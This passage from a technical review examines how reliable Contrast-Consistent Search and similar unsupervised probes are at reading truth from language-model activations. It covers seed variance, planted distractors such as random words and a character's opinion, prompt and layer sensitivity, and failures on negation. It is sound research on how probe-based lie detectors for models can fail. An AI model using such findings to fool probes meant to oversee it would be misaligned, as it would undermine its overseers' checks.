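Farquhar and colleagues show the spreads over their 50 seeds only as plots, so there are no standard deviations to compare with those for Llama-2-7b. They do report in the text that k-means and CRC-TPC performed well at layer 30 of Chinchilla and varied less across seeds than CCS did. They take this as evidence that CCS's performance comes mostly from the contrast pairs and ordinary unsupervised learning, and little from the consistency term.

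The comparison is uneven because the seed does something different in each method. In CCS it sets the starting weights, and in k-means it sets the two starting centres. In CRC-TPC it affects only a randomised procedure for approximating the principal components, whose exact values are determined by the data, so the results could hardly have varied much. The k-means result is more informative because different starting centres could in principle have produced different clusterings, but mostly didn't.

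There is less evidence for models from 2024. Wen and colleagues ran CCS as a baseline for ICM. Their open models are Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, but they don't state which one they took the activations from. With the best layer and the better of the two labellings, CCS scored 67% on GSM8K (judging solutions to school maths problems), 63% on TruthfulQA (judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions) and 53% on Alpaca (choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies). Fine-tuning on correct labels reached 78% on GSM8K and 92% on TruthfulQA, so CCS had much more room to improve on TruthfulQA than on GSM8K.

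Wen and colleagues report each of these CCS figures with a ± of 0.001 to 0.003 but don't explain what it measures. It can't be the sampling error from the test questions, because 1,000 TruthfulQA questions alone would give a sampling error of about 1.5 points. If it is a spread over seeds, CCS reached almost the same mediocre accuracy every time. But Wen and colleagues used the hyperparameters of the original CCS paper, and if they also kept the best of ten runs, as Burns and colleagues did, that selection would have removed most of the seed variance before they computed the spread.

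*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) is the newest evaluation of CCS found in a limited literature search. It again uses Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and it doesn't report the number of seeds or how much the results varied. In one test without a planted distractor, probes had to distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. CCS reached an AUROC of 0.75 with the 8B model and a balanced training set. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing gives 0.5. The search found no seed-by-seed CCS results for any model released in 2025 or 2026, so the success rates above come from a 2023 model.

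Canavan and colleagues also argue that the usual test datasets make such methods look better than they are, because in many of them no feature is more prominent than truth, the true and false answers are balanced, and the model can answer every question. The city location and number comparison datasets, on which all thirty of Schouten and Bloem's runs succeeded, fit this description well. The high success rates were therefore measured under conditions that may not hold when someone uses an unsupervised method in practice.

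### Whether accurate runs share a direction

Accuracy alone can partly show whether successful runs have found the same thing. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 1% of the questions can disagree on at most 2% of them, so all thirty runs on city locations must give nearly the same answers. At 87% accuracy, two runs could disagree on as many as 26% of the questions.

In the early-2023 experiments, ten CCS runs on the same dataset ended in roughly the same direction wherever CCS was accurate. This wasn't guaranteed, since runs with different directions might still give the same answers. For GPT-J, the finding holds only for IMDB. The experiments covered only datasets on which a labelled probe reached at least 90% accuracy, so they don't show whether the finding holds for a dataset like RTE.

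The cosine similarity of 0.4 that those experiments counted as large is indeed large for spaces with so many dimensions, although it corresponds to an angle of 66 degrees and would not be large in ordinary geometry. In a space with d dimensions, the similarity of two random directions averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.03 for the 1,024 dimensions of UnifiedQA and about 0.016 for the 4,096 of GPT-J. A similarity of 0.4 is therefore 13 standard deviations from zero for UnifiedQA and 26 for GPT-J. Since the starting directions are random, they are nearly perpendicular, and training must have produced almost all of the similarity.

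Even so, the directions from two runs with a similarity of 0.4 differ considerably. If each direction is made up of a part common to both runs and a private part unrelated to the other run's private part, the common part accounts for 40% of the squared length and the private part for 60%. The private part's effect on the answers depends on how widely the activations spread along it.

Suppose, again as an illustration rather than a published result, that the scores follow a bell curve. If the within-pair differences spread equally along the common and private parts, the two probes will agree on 63% of the questions. If the differences spread five times as widely along the common part, agreement rises to 89%, although the cosine similarity is still 0.4. The confidence term favours directions with a wide spread, so the second case is more plausible for a successful run, and a moderate cosine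 similarity may well understate how much two runs agree.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the answers from CCS with those from CRC-TPC, rather than comparing directions or pairs of CCS runs. Averaged over ten CCS seeds, the two methods agreed on more questions in every case than independent methods of the same accuracy would have. On the models that Fry and colleagues tested, the corresponding directions were far apart. The two studies used different models, so their results can't be combined into one measurement, but they are consistent with the idea that quite different directions can sort questions in much the same way.

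### Many directions or many answers

People disagree most about the twenty perpendicular probes from the early-2023 experiments, which had nearly the same accuracy on UnifiedQA. For GPT-J, accuracy fell somewhat more over the twenty rounds. The experimenter concluded that CCS finds one of many truth-like features, and that it might be hard to tell which one corresponds to what the model believes.

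Collin Burns had hoped that a model would represent only a few truth-like features, so that a small amount of outside information would be enough to pick out the right one. Choosing among twenty directions takes between four and five bits, or about five yes-or-no answers. But combinations of the twenty directions often make good probes too. If each direction can be included or left out, there are about a million combinations, and choosing among them takes twenty bits.

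Burns replied that the twenty probes are equivalent for his purposes if they sort the statements into roughly the same two groups, no matter how many different directions they use. He guessed that true and false statements form two well-separated clusters. In a high-dimensional space, many different boundaries can pass between two such clusters.

Twenty perpendicular probes can each reach 92% accuracy even if only one difference between true and false statements exists. Suppose that the two clusters are equally large and round, with a standard deviation of one in every direction, and that their centres are 12.6 apart. A probe that points straight from one centre to the other makes practically no errors. Twenty perpendicular directions can share this separation equally. Each then has a cosine similarity of 1/√20, or 0.22, with the line between the centres, so the centres are still 2.8 apart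 along each direction. A boundary halfway between them gives an accuracy of 92%.

A majority vote of the twenty probes would test this picture. In round clusters, perpendicular probes make independent errors, so the vote would be almost perfect. If the vote were no more accurate than a single probe, the probes would mostly be making the same mistakes, and so giving much the same answers. Either result would be better evidence of how many distinct features there are than the probes' separate accuracies are.

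A further experiment seemed to favour Burns. The experimenter took the difference between the average activation of true statements and that of false ones, and removed this direction from the data. The accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes then fell to about 50%, whereas removing the direction found by CCS had lowered accuracy by only about one point. Burns took the result as a sign that there is functionally just one truth-like feature, which ordinary CCS doesn't locate precisely.

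One reader objected that this may be a fact about linear algebra rather than language models, and the objection is largely right. Suppose two equally strong features each match the truth on 90% of the statements, with independent errors. The difference between the averages for true and false statements lies along the sum of the features, so removing it leaves only the difference between the features. This remainder is zero where the features agree, and where they disagree it is positive as often for true statements as for false ones. A linear probe therefore finds nothing useful, even though there were two features. The experimenter accepted that the effect isn't specific to neural networks but replied that it isn't universal, since outliers can shift an average and leave enough information for a classifier. Still, the experiment can't distinguish one feature from two when both give the same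 result.

The first UnifiedQA probe is 92% accurate and the second is 91% accurate, so they can disagree on at most 17% of the test questions. Burns is therefore right that these perpendicular directions don't stand for wholly different answers on those datasets. But the probes would disagree on about 16% of the questions if their errors were independent, so we can't tell from the accuracies whether they share their mistakes. That would require comparing their answers question by question. Burns asked for this kind of comparison, but the published results don't include it.

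The bound also applies only to questions like those in the test. Two probes that agree on film reviews might disagree on questions that people can't answer, which are the ones the method is meant for. Burns replies that CCS needs no labels, so researchers can train on the hard questions instead of relying on generalisation from easy ones. That removes one source of disagreement, but accuracy can then no longer be used to show that the probes agree, because nobody knows how accurate they are on such questions. Researchers would have to measure agreement directly, across seeds as well as across perpendicular directions.

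## Runs that settle on another feature

On a standard dataset, accuracy can show that a run has missed the truth, but not which feature it found instead. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added a distractor to the text and scored each probe against both the correct answers and the distractor.

The experiments used the IMDB, BoolQ and DBpedia datasets and three models from 2023 or earlier: Chinchilla, T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL, which is T5-11B further trained to follow instructions. Each compared a standard prompt with a modified one, again with 50 seeds per method.

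### Two random words

In the IMDB experiment, the standard prompt shows a film review and ends with the answer "positive" or "negative". The modified prompt adds a word after the answer, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. Both prompts in a contrast pair get the same word.

On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods classified sentiment well with the standard prompt. With "Banana" or "Shed" added, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. CRC-TPC and k-means separated the reviews by the added word instead. The CCS runs split into two groups. A substantial number identified the added word with 100% accuracy, and the others hadn't found sentiment either, since their accuracy on it was at chance.

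DBpedia is a clearer case of two competing features, with the correct choice lying along the top principal component of Chinchilla's activations and the extra word along the second. CRC-TPC and k-means predicted the correct choice well. Some CCS runs also found the correct choice, while others found the extra word.

T5-11B gave results like Chinchilla's on IMDB and BoolQ, with lower accuracies. T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant to the extra words, but some of its CCS runs still learned them.

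### Why a probe for the word has a low loss

In the online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that this result should be impossible. Both halves of a pair end in the same word, so a probe that detects "Banana" gives both the same probability, which is the worst possible result on the consistency term.

The authors answered that the probe detects a pairing of the word with the answer. It gives a high probability to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed", and a low probability to the other two combinations.

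| End of the text | Probe for the word | Probe for the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 |
| negative. Banana | 1 | 0 |
| positive. Shed | 0 | 0 |
| negative. Shed | 0 | 1 |
| CCS loss (symmetric version) | 1 | 0 |

For a "Banana" review, the probe for the pairing gives 1 to the "positive" half and 0 to the "negative" half, so its averaged answer is "positive". For a "Shed" review, its averaged answer is always "negative". The probe therefore achieves a perfect loss by sorting the reviews by the extra word.

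Normalisation doesn't remove the pairing, because the pairing already averages to zero in both the "positive" and "negative" texts. Half the texts in each group have "Banana" and half have "Shed".

The reader still doubted that a model would represent this pairing, which is an exclusive-or (XOR) of two features. A linear probe can't compute an XOR from one direction for the answer and another for the word, so the model must represent the combination in a third direction for the probe to find it. The researchers said they had seen this in visualisations they left out of the paper. They suggested that models do it because the third direction lets later layers compute any yes-or-no function of the two features linearly, but they said the idea that models do this widely was speculation.

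Their account makes a testable prediction. Suppose a researcher normalises away the difference between "true" and "false", then trains a probe on labelled examples to tell those two words apart in texts that all end in "banana". The probe should be wrong nearly every time on texts that end in "shed".

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) gives the same explanation in symbols and cites later evidence that language models represent XORs of unrelated features. In its derivation, three differences between the halves of a pair survive normalisation, and any of them can produce a low loss: truth, the pairing of the answer with the word, and a pairing of truth with the word.

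A probe for the last of these would group positive "Banana" reviews with negative "Shed" reviews, so it would score 50% on both sentiment and the word. This might explain the Chinchilla runs on IMDB that followed neither feature, but Farquhar and colleagues didn't score their probes against this grouping.

### A character's stated opinion

No real dataset has "Banana" or "Shed" at the end of every text, so the next experiment used a more natural distractor. The prompt introduces Alice, an expert on the sentiment of film reviews whose answers everyone copies. Farquhar and colleagues chose her opinion of each review at random and added it in a sentence after the review. The prompt ends with the question "What do you think?" and one of the two answers.

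With Chinchilla, the CCS, CRC-TPC and k-means methods all predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to predict the sentiment of the review. The CCS runs no longer split into two groups. A single mention of her opinion was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla and T5-11B, and the pattern was similar on the other two datasets. In T5-FLAN-XXL, the effect appeared only when Alice repeated her view in several sentences, and the CCS runs were more divided.

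The Chinchilla runs would look like a success to a researcher without labels, since fifty random starts give much the same answers and two simpler methods agree with them. The split on DBpedia is more useful as a warning, because the researcher can see, even without labels, that two groups of runs sort the questions differently and that at most one group can be right.

What the probes found in this experiment is less certain. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same results by checking whether the two opinion words match. If Alice thinks the review is positive, the word "positive" occurs twice in one half of the pair, while the other half has one "positive" and one "negative". This again pairs the answer with a word elsewhere in the text, and it requires no representation of anyone's opinion. The prompt also states that everyone copies Alice, which makes her word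 more likely to come next. The experiment is strong evidence that CCS can miss the truth in every run, but weak evidence that it finds a character's beliefs.

### A character who gets companies wrong

The last of these experiments removes the matching words. Each DBpedia question shows a short text and two possible topics, and Farquhar and colleagues chose the texts so that half were about companies. The prompt begins with three worked examples in which Alice names the topic. She is always right in the standard version, but in the modified version she is an anti-capitalist who avoids the answer "Company" and gets both company examples wrong. Alice has not yet given an opinion on the final question, so a probe has no word of hers to match.

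Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answers for the company texts but did well on the other topics. A probe that matches Alice's answer on every text scores 0% on companies and 100% on the rest. Its accuracy over the whole dataset is 50%, the same as guessing, even though it has learned a consistent rule.

CRC-TPC and k-means mostly classified the company texts correctly. Farquhar and colleagues still consider them vulnerable, because the activations form four clusters, and a method could divide these by the correct choice or by whether the text is about a company. Accuracy was high on T5-FLAN-XXL with both prompts, and again the correct choice happened to be the more prominent of the two features. On T5-11B, CCS scored about 60% on the other topics and much better on companies, even when Alice was always right. The probes had apparently learned to recognise company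 texts, a distractor that came from the choice of texts rather than from Alice.

It is debatable whether the probes that followed Alice were wrong. The final line of the prompt reports what Alice says, and the earlier examples make it likely that she will mislabel a company. A probe that matches her answers may therefore have found which ending fits the text, while the others found the topic. The experiment clearly shows that a probe's starting weights determine which of the two it finds, but it doesn't show which one the model takes to be true.

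Even labels don't fully remove this ambiguity. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used yes-or-no questions with known answers to fit a factuality direction in the 2025 model Gemma 3. Some of the training questions came after an instruction to give the opposite answer to everything, so that the direction would track facts and not just the expected reply. They then replayed a conversation about whether the model is conscious. Basic science questions kept their places along the direction, but questions related to the conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, switched sides. Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be adapting to a role that the conversation suggests.

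### The same experiments on newer models

Laurito and colleagues repeated the three experiments in 2024, with 50 fits per setting. Their main model was Mistral-7B, and they also used Llama-3-8B, Gemma-7B and three others.

The random words had at least as strong an effect as before. On Mistral-7B, logistic regression trained with labels still classified sentiment with 94% accuracy, but CCS averaged 53% and CRC-TPC 51%. All the CCS probes were near chance on sentiment and classified the random word with high accuracy, whereas on Chinchilla only some had done so. Whether some or all runs settle on a distractor therefore depends on the model as well as the text.

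Alice's stated opinion had a weaker effect. On Mistral-7B, CCS averaged 56% accuracy, against 68% for CRC-TPC and 85% for logistic regression. Most CCS probes were at chance on sentiment, but only a few followed Alice's opinion instead, so a low score on the distractor doesn't show that a probe has found the truth. On the other models, Alice's opinion often distracted the probes, though less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

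The experiment with the companies failed to replicate when Laurito and colleagues tried it on three models. CCS was highly accurate on all three. Of the six models the two studies tested this way, only Chinchilla had runs that split between Alice's view and the truth. Chinchilla is also much the largest of the six, and a larger model may track a character's views better. Until someone repeats the experiment on a model of that size, the near-even split has been shown only in one model from 2022.

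Canavan and colleagues tested a similar distractor on Llama 3.1 8B in 2026. Each question showed two solutions to a school maths problem and asked whether the first was more correct. A line in the prompt reported a professor's answer, which matched one of the solutions at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods, including some that use no probe, by more than ten percentage points. Accuracy mostly stayed within five points of its original level when Canavan and colleagues instead gave one solution unusual punctuation, and within two points when they changed its tense. They suggest that the professor's answer is the most prominent of the three features. Without results for each seed, a fall of ten points could mean that every run did a little worse or that a few runs followed the professor's answer completely.

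### Distractors already in the text

CCS can also go wrong when nobody has planted a distracting feature. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) applied it to LLaMA 30b, an early model from Meta. Each contrast pair consisted of a statement about science or companies and its negation, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

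The probes consistently reached a low loss, but their accuracy ranged from 50% to 57% across training runs. The table gives the figures for three of the model's 60 layers.

| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average probability, plain statements | Average probability, negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |

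At layers 56 and 60, the probes had learned to detect negation. They classified nearly every plain statement as true and nearly every negated one as false, although only about half of each group was true. Normalisation is meant to prevent this degenerate solution. At layer 52, the probes had learned some other feature, which Levinstein and Herrmann couldn't identify.

These figures are limited evidence about ordinary CCS, because the probes in the table had a hidden layer of 100 units and so weren't linear. After normalisation, any linear probe gives plain and negated statements the same average score before the sigmoid, so it could hardly put nearly all of one group near one and nearly all of the other near zero. A network with a hidden layer can use differences that normalisation doesn't remove, such as how the activations vary together within each group. Levinstein and Herrmann tried several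 other methods and settings without getting better accuracy, but their evidence that the probes detect negation comes from the nonlinear ones.

The wording of the pairs probably matters too. Schouten and Bloem trained linear probes on a later model from the same family, using pairs that differ in a final answer word, and the probes succeeded in every run on simple statements about cities.

Probes trained with labels also failed on negation. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on plain true and false statements, and these scored 81 to 83% on plain science statements from a separate dataset. On negated science statements they scored 37 to 41%, which is worse than guessing. A probe that detects whether the earth and the sun belong together in a sentence, but ignores "doesn't", would fail this way. Adding the plain science statements and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training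 data raised accuracy on the negated science statements to only 53 to 60%. *Truth is universal*, a later paper that cites this failure, reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy, so better probes for such statements seem to exist.

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that coherence can't single out truth, whatever the data. One of their examples is a probe that detects whether a statement is "true and commonly believed". The probability that a statement has this property and the probability that it doesn't add up to one, just as they do for truth. The example is weaker than it looks, because CCS applies the same probe to a statement and its negation. For a little-known fact, neither is both true and commonly believed, so the probe would give both a probability near zero and incur a high loss. Their other example, "believed by most people", avoids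 this problem wherever most people hold a view one way or the other. It is also more worrying, since the purpose of searching without labels is to avoid relying on what people believe.

Canavan and colleagues found competing features of this kind in two existing datasets. LIAR labels political statements for factual correctness and has unrelated labels for political leaning. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels. They still did when the prompt asked about factual correctness, except for answers from combinations of many principal components. In a set of comments from news sites, prompts that asked whether a comment was sexually explicit mostly produced answers that matched the toxicity labels at least as well as the labels for sexually explicit content. PCA, which has no random starting weights, made the same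 mistakes as CCS, so running more seeds would not have corrected them.

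## Variation across prompts, token positions, layers and samples

A new seed changes only where the search starts. Before the search, the researcher chooses how to word the question, which token and layer to read, and which examples to train on. These choices can also change a probe's answers, and without labels the researcher has little basis for choosing.

### Prompts

The most complete figures on prompt wording come from Burns and colleagues, who compared CCS with calibrated zero-shot answers. In the zero-shot method, the researcher takes the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability, after shifting the threshold so that half of the answers fall on each side. The table gives average accuracies in percent, with the standard deviation across prompts in brackets.

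| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | CRC-TPC | Labelled ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 (6.2) | 62.1 (4.1) | 65.7 (4.9) | 79.8 (2.5) |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 (6.0) | 78.5 (3.8) | 77.0 (4.9) | 86.1 (2.2) |
| GPT-J | 56.0 (5.2) | 61.7 (2.5) | 60.8 (3.2) | 78.1 (2.3) |
| T5 | 58.8 (6.1) | 71.5 (3.0) | 68.3 (4.6) | 84.6 (3.1) |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 (7.1) | 82.1 (2.7) | 78.8 (3.0) | 89.8 (1.9) |
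| Average | 67.2 (6.1) | 71.2 (3.2) | 70.1 (4.1) | 83.7 (2.4) |

To get the 3.2 points for CCS, Burns and colleagues computed the standard deviation over the 8 to 13 prompts of each dataset, separately for each model. They then averaged over ten datasets and five models. (A sixth model, T0, had already trained on nine of the datasets, so they left it out.)

By default, Burns and colleagues trained each probe on all of a dataset's prompts together and then scored it on each one, so the 3.2 points measure how much a probe's performance varies across wordings it was trained on. Training a separate probe on each prompt might produce a wider spread. They also calculated the 3.2-point figure after keeping only the run with the lowest loss out of ten and taking the better of the two labellings.

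Choosing whichever labelling puts accuracy above 50% can itself reduce the spread. If the accuracies over prompts follow a bell curve centred on 50%, flipping every accuracy below 50% removes about 40% of the standard deviation. Zero-shot answers are not flipped, so the comparison is uneven for weak models. The flip matters less at high accuracy, so UnifiedQA gives the fairest comparison. On that model, CCS still varies much less than the zero-shot answers (2.7 points against 7.1). A probe trained on correct answers varies by 2.4 points on average, so CCS is only slightly more sensitive to wording.

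Farquhar and colleagues found a case on TruthfulQA where wording matters more. Their default prompt shows a question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. A "literal" version first instructs the model to interpret each question literally, research the answer carefully and avoid common myths. A "professor" version presents the same text as instructions given to a Professor Smith. The wording comes from the paper that introduced TruthfulQA, so a researcher might plausibly choose it.

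On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods, especially CRC-TPC and k-means, did poorly with the default prompt and better with either of the other two. The differences were less systematic on the other two models. T5-11B mostly scored at chance whatever the prompt, while k-means on T5-FLAN-XXL did clearly better with the professor prompt.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that there is no principled reason to prefer any of the three prompts. The argument for CCS is that truth has a logical structure that the loss can detect, but a true answer and its negation have the same structure under all three prompts. The loss therefore gives no reason to expect that an instruction to interpret questions literally will help. A researcher who prefers the prompt with that instruction because it scores highest has used labels to choose it. Farquhar and colleagues add that the instruction shouldn't matter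 if these methods detected knowledge.

That last step is debatable. What happens when you break a mirror has one answer in folklore and another in fact, and the instruction determines which counts as true. Burns and colleagues also acknowledge that CCS can work only if the model actively evaluates whether its input is true, and some prompts may be better than others at making it do so. Either way, the researcher must know in advance which wording produces the right evaluation. If two prompts gave different answers to a question nobody can check, the method would give no way to tell which was right.

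Training on several prompt templates at once doesn't reliably help. Farquhar and colleagues compared one template with several and saw no major effect. On IMDB with Chinchilla, training on a single template gave slightly higher accuracy and less variation across seeds.

### Token position

CCS usually reads the activations at the answer word, which ends the text. The early-2023 experiments on UnifiedQA and GPT-J tested the effect of adding text after it. UnifiedQA was unaffected. On GPT-J, adding a full stop made no difference, but accuracy at the last layer fell sharply after "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:". These phrases did less harm eight layers earlier (GPT-J has 28 layers), although the two layers were about equally accurate without them.

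The experimenter tentatively suggests that GPT-J's last layer keeps mainly the information needed to predict the next token. Right after an answer, that information is often related to whether the answer was correct, but after "Mark for this question:" the model has to predict something else. However, a probe trained with labels still did well at the last layer with the phrase in place, so whether the answer was correct must still have been linearly readable there. The experimenter couldn't explain this result. One possibility is that truth had become less prominent, which would hurt CCS much more than a labelled probe.

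Burns and colleagues moved the answer much further from the end by putting "positive" or "negative" in an opening sentence, before the whole review. They then read DeBERTa's activations at the last token. CCS classified 93.7% of Amazon reviews correctly, almost the same as with the usual order. A zero-shot method that used the model's outputs at the same token reached 71.6%. So CCS doesn't always need the answer to come last, although they tested this on a single model and one of the easiest datasets.

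In Schouten and Bloem's results for Llama-2-7b, moving from the answer word to the full stop, one token later, changed the median accuracy by at most one point on five of their nine datasets and by seven or eight points on the other four. Accuracy rose on EntailmentBank and fell on number comparisons.

The move also changed how much the seed mattered. Runs varied widely at the answer word on SNLI but at the full stop on EntailmentBank, so a researcher can't avoid bad runs by always choosing the same one of these tokens.

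### Layers

Burns and colleagues ran CCS on every second layer of their six models and plotted the accuracy averaged over datasets. For T5 and UnifiedQA, CCS was more accurate on the middle layers than on the last ones.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" reports a test with a misleading prefix, a list of questions with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The prefix lowered UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the output. CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8% on the encoder's activations but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on the decoder's. The prefix therefore widened the gap between encoder and decoder from about one point to about ten.

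The prefix may do harm because its text is unusual rather than because its answers are false, since Burns and colleagues found that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect.

Farquhar and colleagues also varied the layer and found their results "not that sensitive" to it, though layer 30 of Chinchilla's 80 was often a good choice. When the prompt contained Alice's opinion, probes at every layer tended to predict her opinion instead of the truth, so using a different layer would not have solved that problem.

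*Truth-value judgment in language models* gives more exact figures. It applies several kinds of probe to every layer of Llama-2 models to judge a hypothesis that comes after one or more premises. The researchers trained one set on text without the premises and another on text with them. Besides CCS, they tried their own variant, Contrast-Consistent Reflection (CCR), which looks for a plane in which the two halves of each contrast pair are mirror images. They designed it to converge more stably than CCS.

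For each setting, the table compares the layer with the highest accuracy to the layer whose probe responded most consistently to changes in the premises. The last column applies the better-of-two-labellings rule to the most consistent layer.

| Probe and model | Dataset | Premises in training | Most accurate layer | Most consistent layer | Same layer, better labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS, Llama-2-7b | EntailmentBank | No | 71% (layer 19) | 34% (layer 22) | 66% |
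| CCS, Llama-2-7b | SNLI | No | 70% (layer 18) | 37% (layer 24) | 63% |
| CCS, Llama-2-7b | EntailmentBank | Yes | 91% (layer 28) | 89% (layer 14) | 89% |
| CCS, Llama-2-7b | SNLI | Yes | 92% (layer 18) | 88% (layer 15) | 88% |
| CCR, Llama-2-7b | SNLI | Yes | 88% (layer 18) | 54% (layer 15) | 54% |
| CCR, Llama-2-13b | SNLI | No | 78% (layer 16) | 12% (layer 20) | 88% |

Most of the large differences are differences of sign. At layer 20 of the 13-billion-parameter model, the CCR probe gave an average probability of 0.28 to hypotheses that follow from the premise and 0.71 to those that contradict it. It separated the two kinds better than the layer 16 probe did, but with the labels reversed. For the CCS probes, the gaps of 37 and 33 points shrink to 5 and 7 once the signs agree.

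In the fifth row, at layer 15, CCR scored 54%, while CCS scored 88% and a labelled logistic regression 93%. A reversed sign can't explain CCR's low score. The answer could be read from that layer, but CCR failed to find it. The published tables give one figure per layer and no spread over seeds, so the failure could be due to the layer or to a single unlucky run.

SNLI is an odd test for probes trained without premises, because its statements describe a picture that the model is not given. Without the premise, "The children are wet" is neither true nor false. A probe can then learn only from accidental patterns in the wording, so the resulting direction is unsurprisingly a poor guide to truth.

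Sadiekh and colleagues tested whether probes could separate harmful statements from safe ones, such as the claim that women are too emotional to lead from the claim that they are effective leaders. This task is related to separating false statements from true ones, but not the same. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma, the probes reached 75% accuracy in only 28% of the layers. In smaller models, they did so in 1.6%.

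One study averaged ten runs at each layer, which conceals the seed variance. Its results varied less in encoders than in decoders, and less in models with additional training, such as instruction tuning. But it pooled results over many layers and models, so the narrower spread doesn't mean that repeated runs on one layer agree more.

### Training samples

To find out how much text CCS needs, Burns and colleagues trained it on 1, 2, 4 and more contrast pairs, drawing 32 random samples at each size. CCS sometimes did well with a single pair, though they note high variance across datasets. But the averages used for normalisation must have come from a larger set of unlabelled texts, because normalising one pair by its own averages would subtract each text's activations from themselves and leave only zeros.

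Burns and colleagues plotted the average over the 32 samples. If accuracy varied from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 10 points, that average would have a standard error of only 1.8 points, so the curve could look smooth even if individual results were very unreliable. They also used the prompt with the highest zero-shot accuracy for each model and dataset, which requires labels to identify.

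Changing the training dataset can have little effect on average accuracy. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, compared with 71.2% for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. This suggests that training on an easy dataset can find a direction that works about as well on other datasets as one trained on them. But large gains on some datasets could be offsetting losses on others.

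Training on all ten datasets together raised average accuracy by only 0.3 points, but the effect varied by model. T0's accuracy rose from 77.6% to 84.8%. T5's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 72.7%, but its standard deviation across prompts doubled from 3.0 to 6.0 points.

### Text before the question

A trained probe can also give different answers to the same statement depending on what comes before it. Only relevant context should have this effect. *Truth-value judgment in language models* tested both relevant and irrelevant context, creating the irrelevant context by replacing the premises with unrelated ones or with random letters. In the random-letter version, "Fog is made of water droplets" became "Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk".

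The researchers divided the change in the probe's output after an irrelevant premise by the change after the real one. A score of 1 means both premises had the same effect, and 0 means the irrelevant one had none. The most accurate CCS probe trained on EntailmentBank without premises scored 0.95 for random letters and 1.08 for unrelated premises. The most accurate one trained with premises scored 0.48 and 0.55.

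The real premises raised the average probability of a correct hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.58 for the first probe and from 0.50 to 0.86 for the second. The second probe's scores therefore have a much larger denominator, and its lower scores don't show that gibberish disturbed it less. Multiplying the average changes by the scores gives a rough shift from random letters of 8 percentage points for the first probe and 17 for the second.

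More seeds wouldn't remove this problem. Logistic regression trained with labels on text without premises scored 1.04 and 0.90, and the model's own output probabilities scored 0.96 and 0.90. The problem therefore seems to come mostly from how the model represents the text, which is the same in every run.

Probes can also be insensitive to context that should matter. When the premise was followed by "is incorrect" instead of "is correct", the average probability that the CCS probe trained with premises gave to correct hypotheses fell from 0.86 to 0.56 on EntailmentBank, but only from 0.87 to 0.82 on SNLI. The SNLI probe's output therefore depended little on whether the text called the premise correct or incorrect.

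Sadiekh and colleagues measured the effect of wording with a contradiction index for pairs of opposing statements, A and B:

CI = p(A, Yes)·p(B, Yes) + p(A, No)·p(B, No)

The index is high when a probe accepts both statements in a pair or rejects both. In the larger models, it differed by only 0.073 on average between pairs opposed by "not" and pairs opposed by different phrasing. Replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed it by 0.322. Sadiekh and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to meaning and are robust to rephrasing. The evidence for robustness is weaker, because the two kinds of pair contain different statements and similar averages can hide large changes on individual statements.

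### Comparison with seed variance

These experiments used different models and measures, so their results can only be compared roughly.

| What varies | Source | Size of the variation in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Schouten and Bloem | Best and worst of 30 runs at most 3 points apart in 11 of 18 settings, but 41 and 46 points apart in two |
| Prompt | Burns and colleagues | Standard deviation of 3.2 points on average |
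| Token | Schouten and Bloem | Median changes by at most 1 point on five datasets and by 7 or 8 on four |
| Layer | *Truth-value judgment in language models* | CCS changes by 2 to 7 points between two selected layers, with signs matched |
| Training dataset | Burns and colleagues | Average changes by 0.6 points when Amazon replaces each dataset's own training data |

If accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of nine prompts are about three standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts corresponds to a range of nearly 10 points. The range over seeds is much smaller than that in most of Schouten and Bloem's settings. But when some runs find truth and others find something else, the seed matters far more than any of the other choices usually do.

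The figure for prompts would probably be higher without the selection among ten runs. If half of all runs score 90% and half score 50%, the standard deviation over seeds is 20 points. A researcher who trained one probe per prompt would then find a standard deviation of about 20 points across prompts, even if the wording made no difference. The same problem affects any comparison of layers or tokens that uses one run for each.

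To separate these effects, a researcher would have to train probes with several seeds for every combination of prompt, token and layer, and compare the variation within combinations with the variation between them. Five prompts, two tokens, four layers and ten seeds make 400 runs, which is practical because a linear probe trains quickly once the activations have been saved. The researcher should report the seed variance for each combination, because a single figure for SNLI would average results from a token where some runs fail completely with results from the next token, where none do.

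## Random starts in the search for coherent labels

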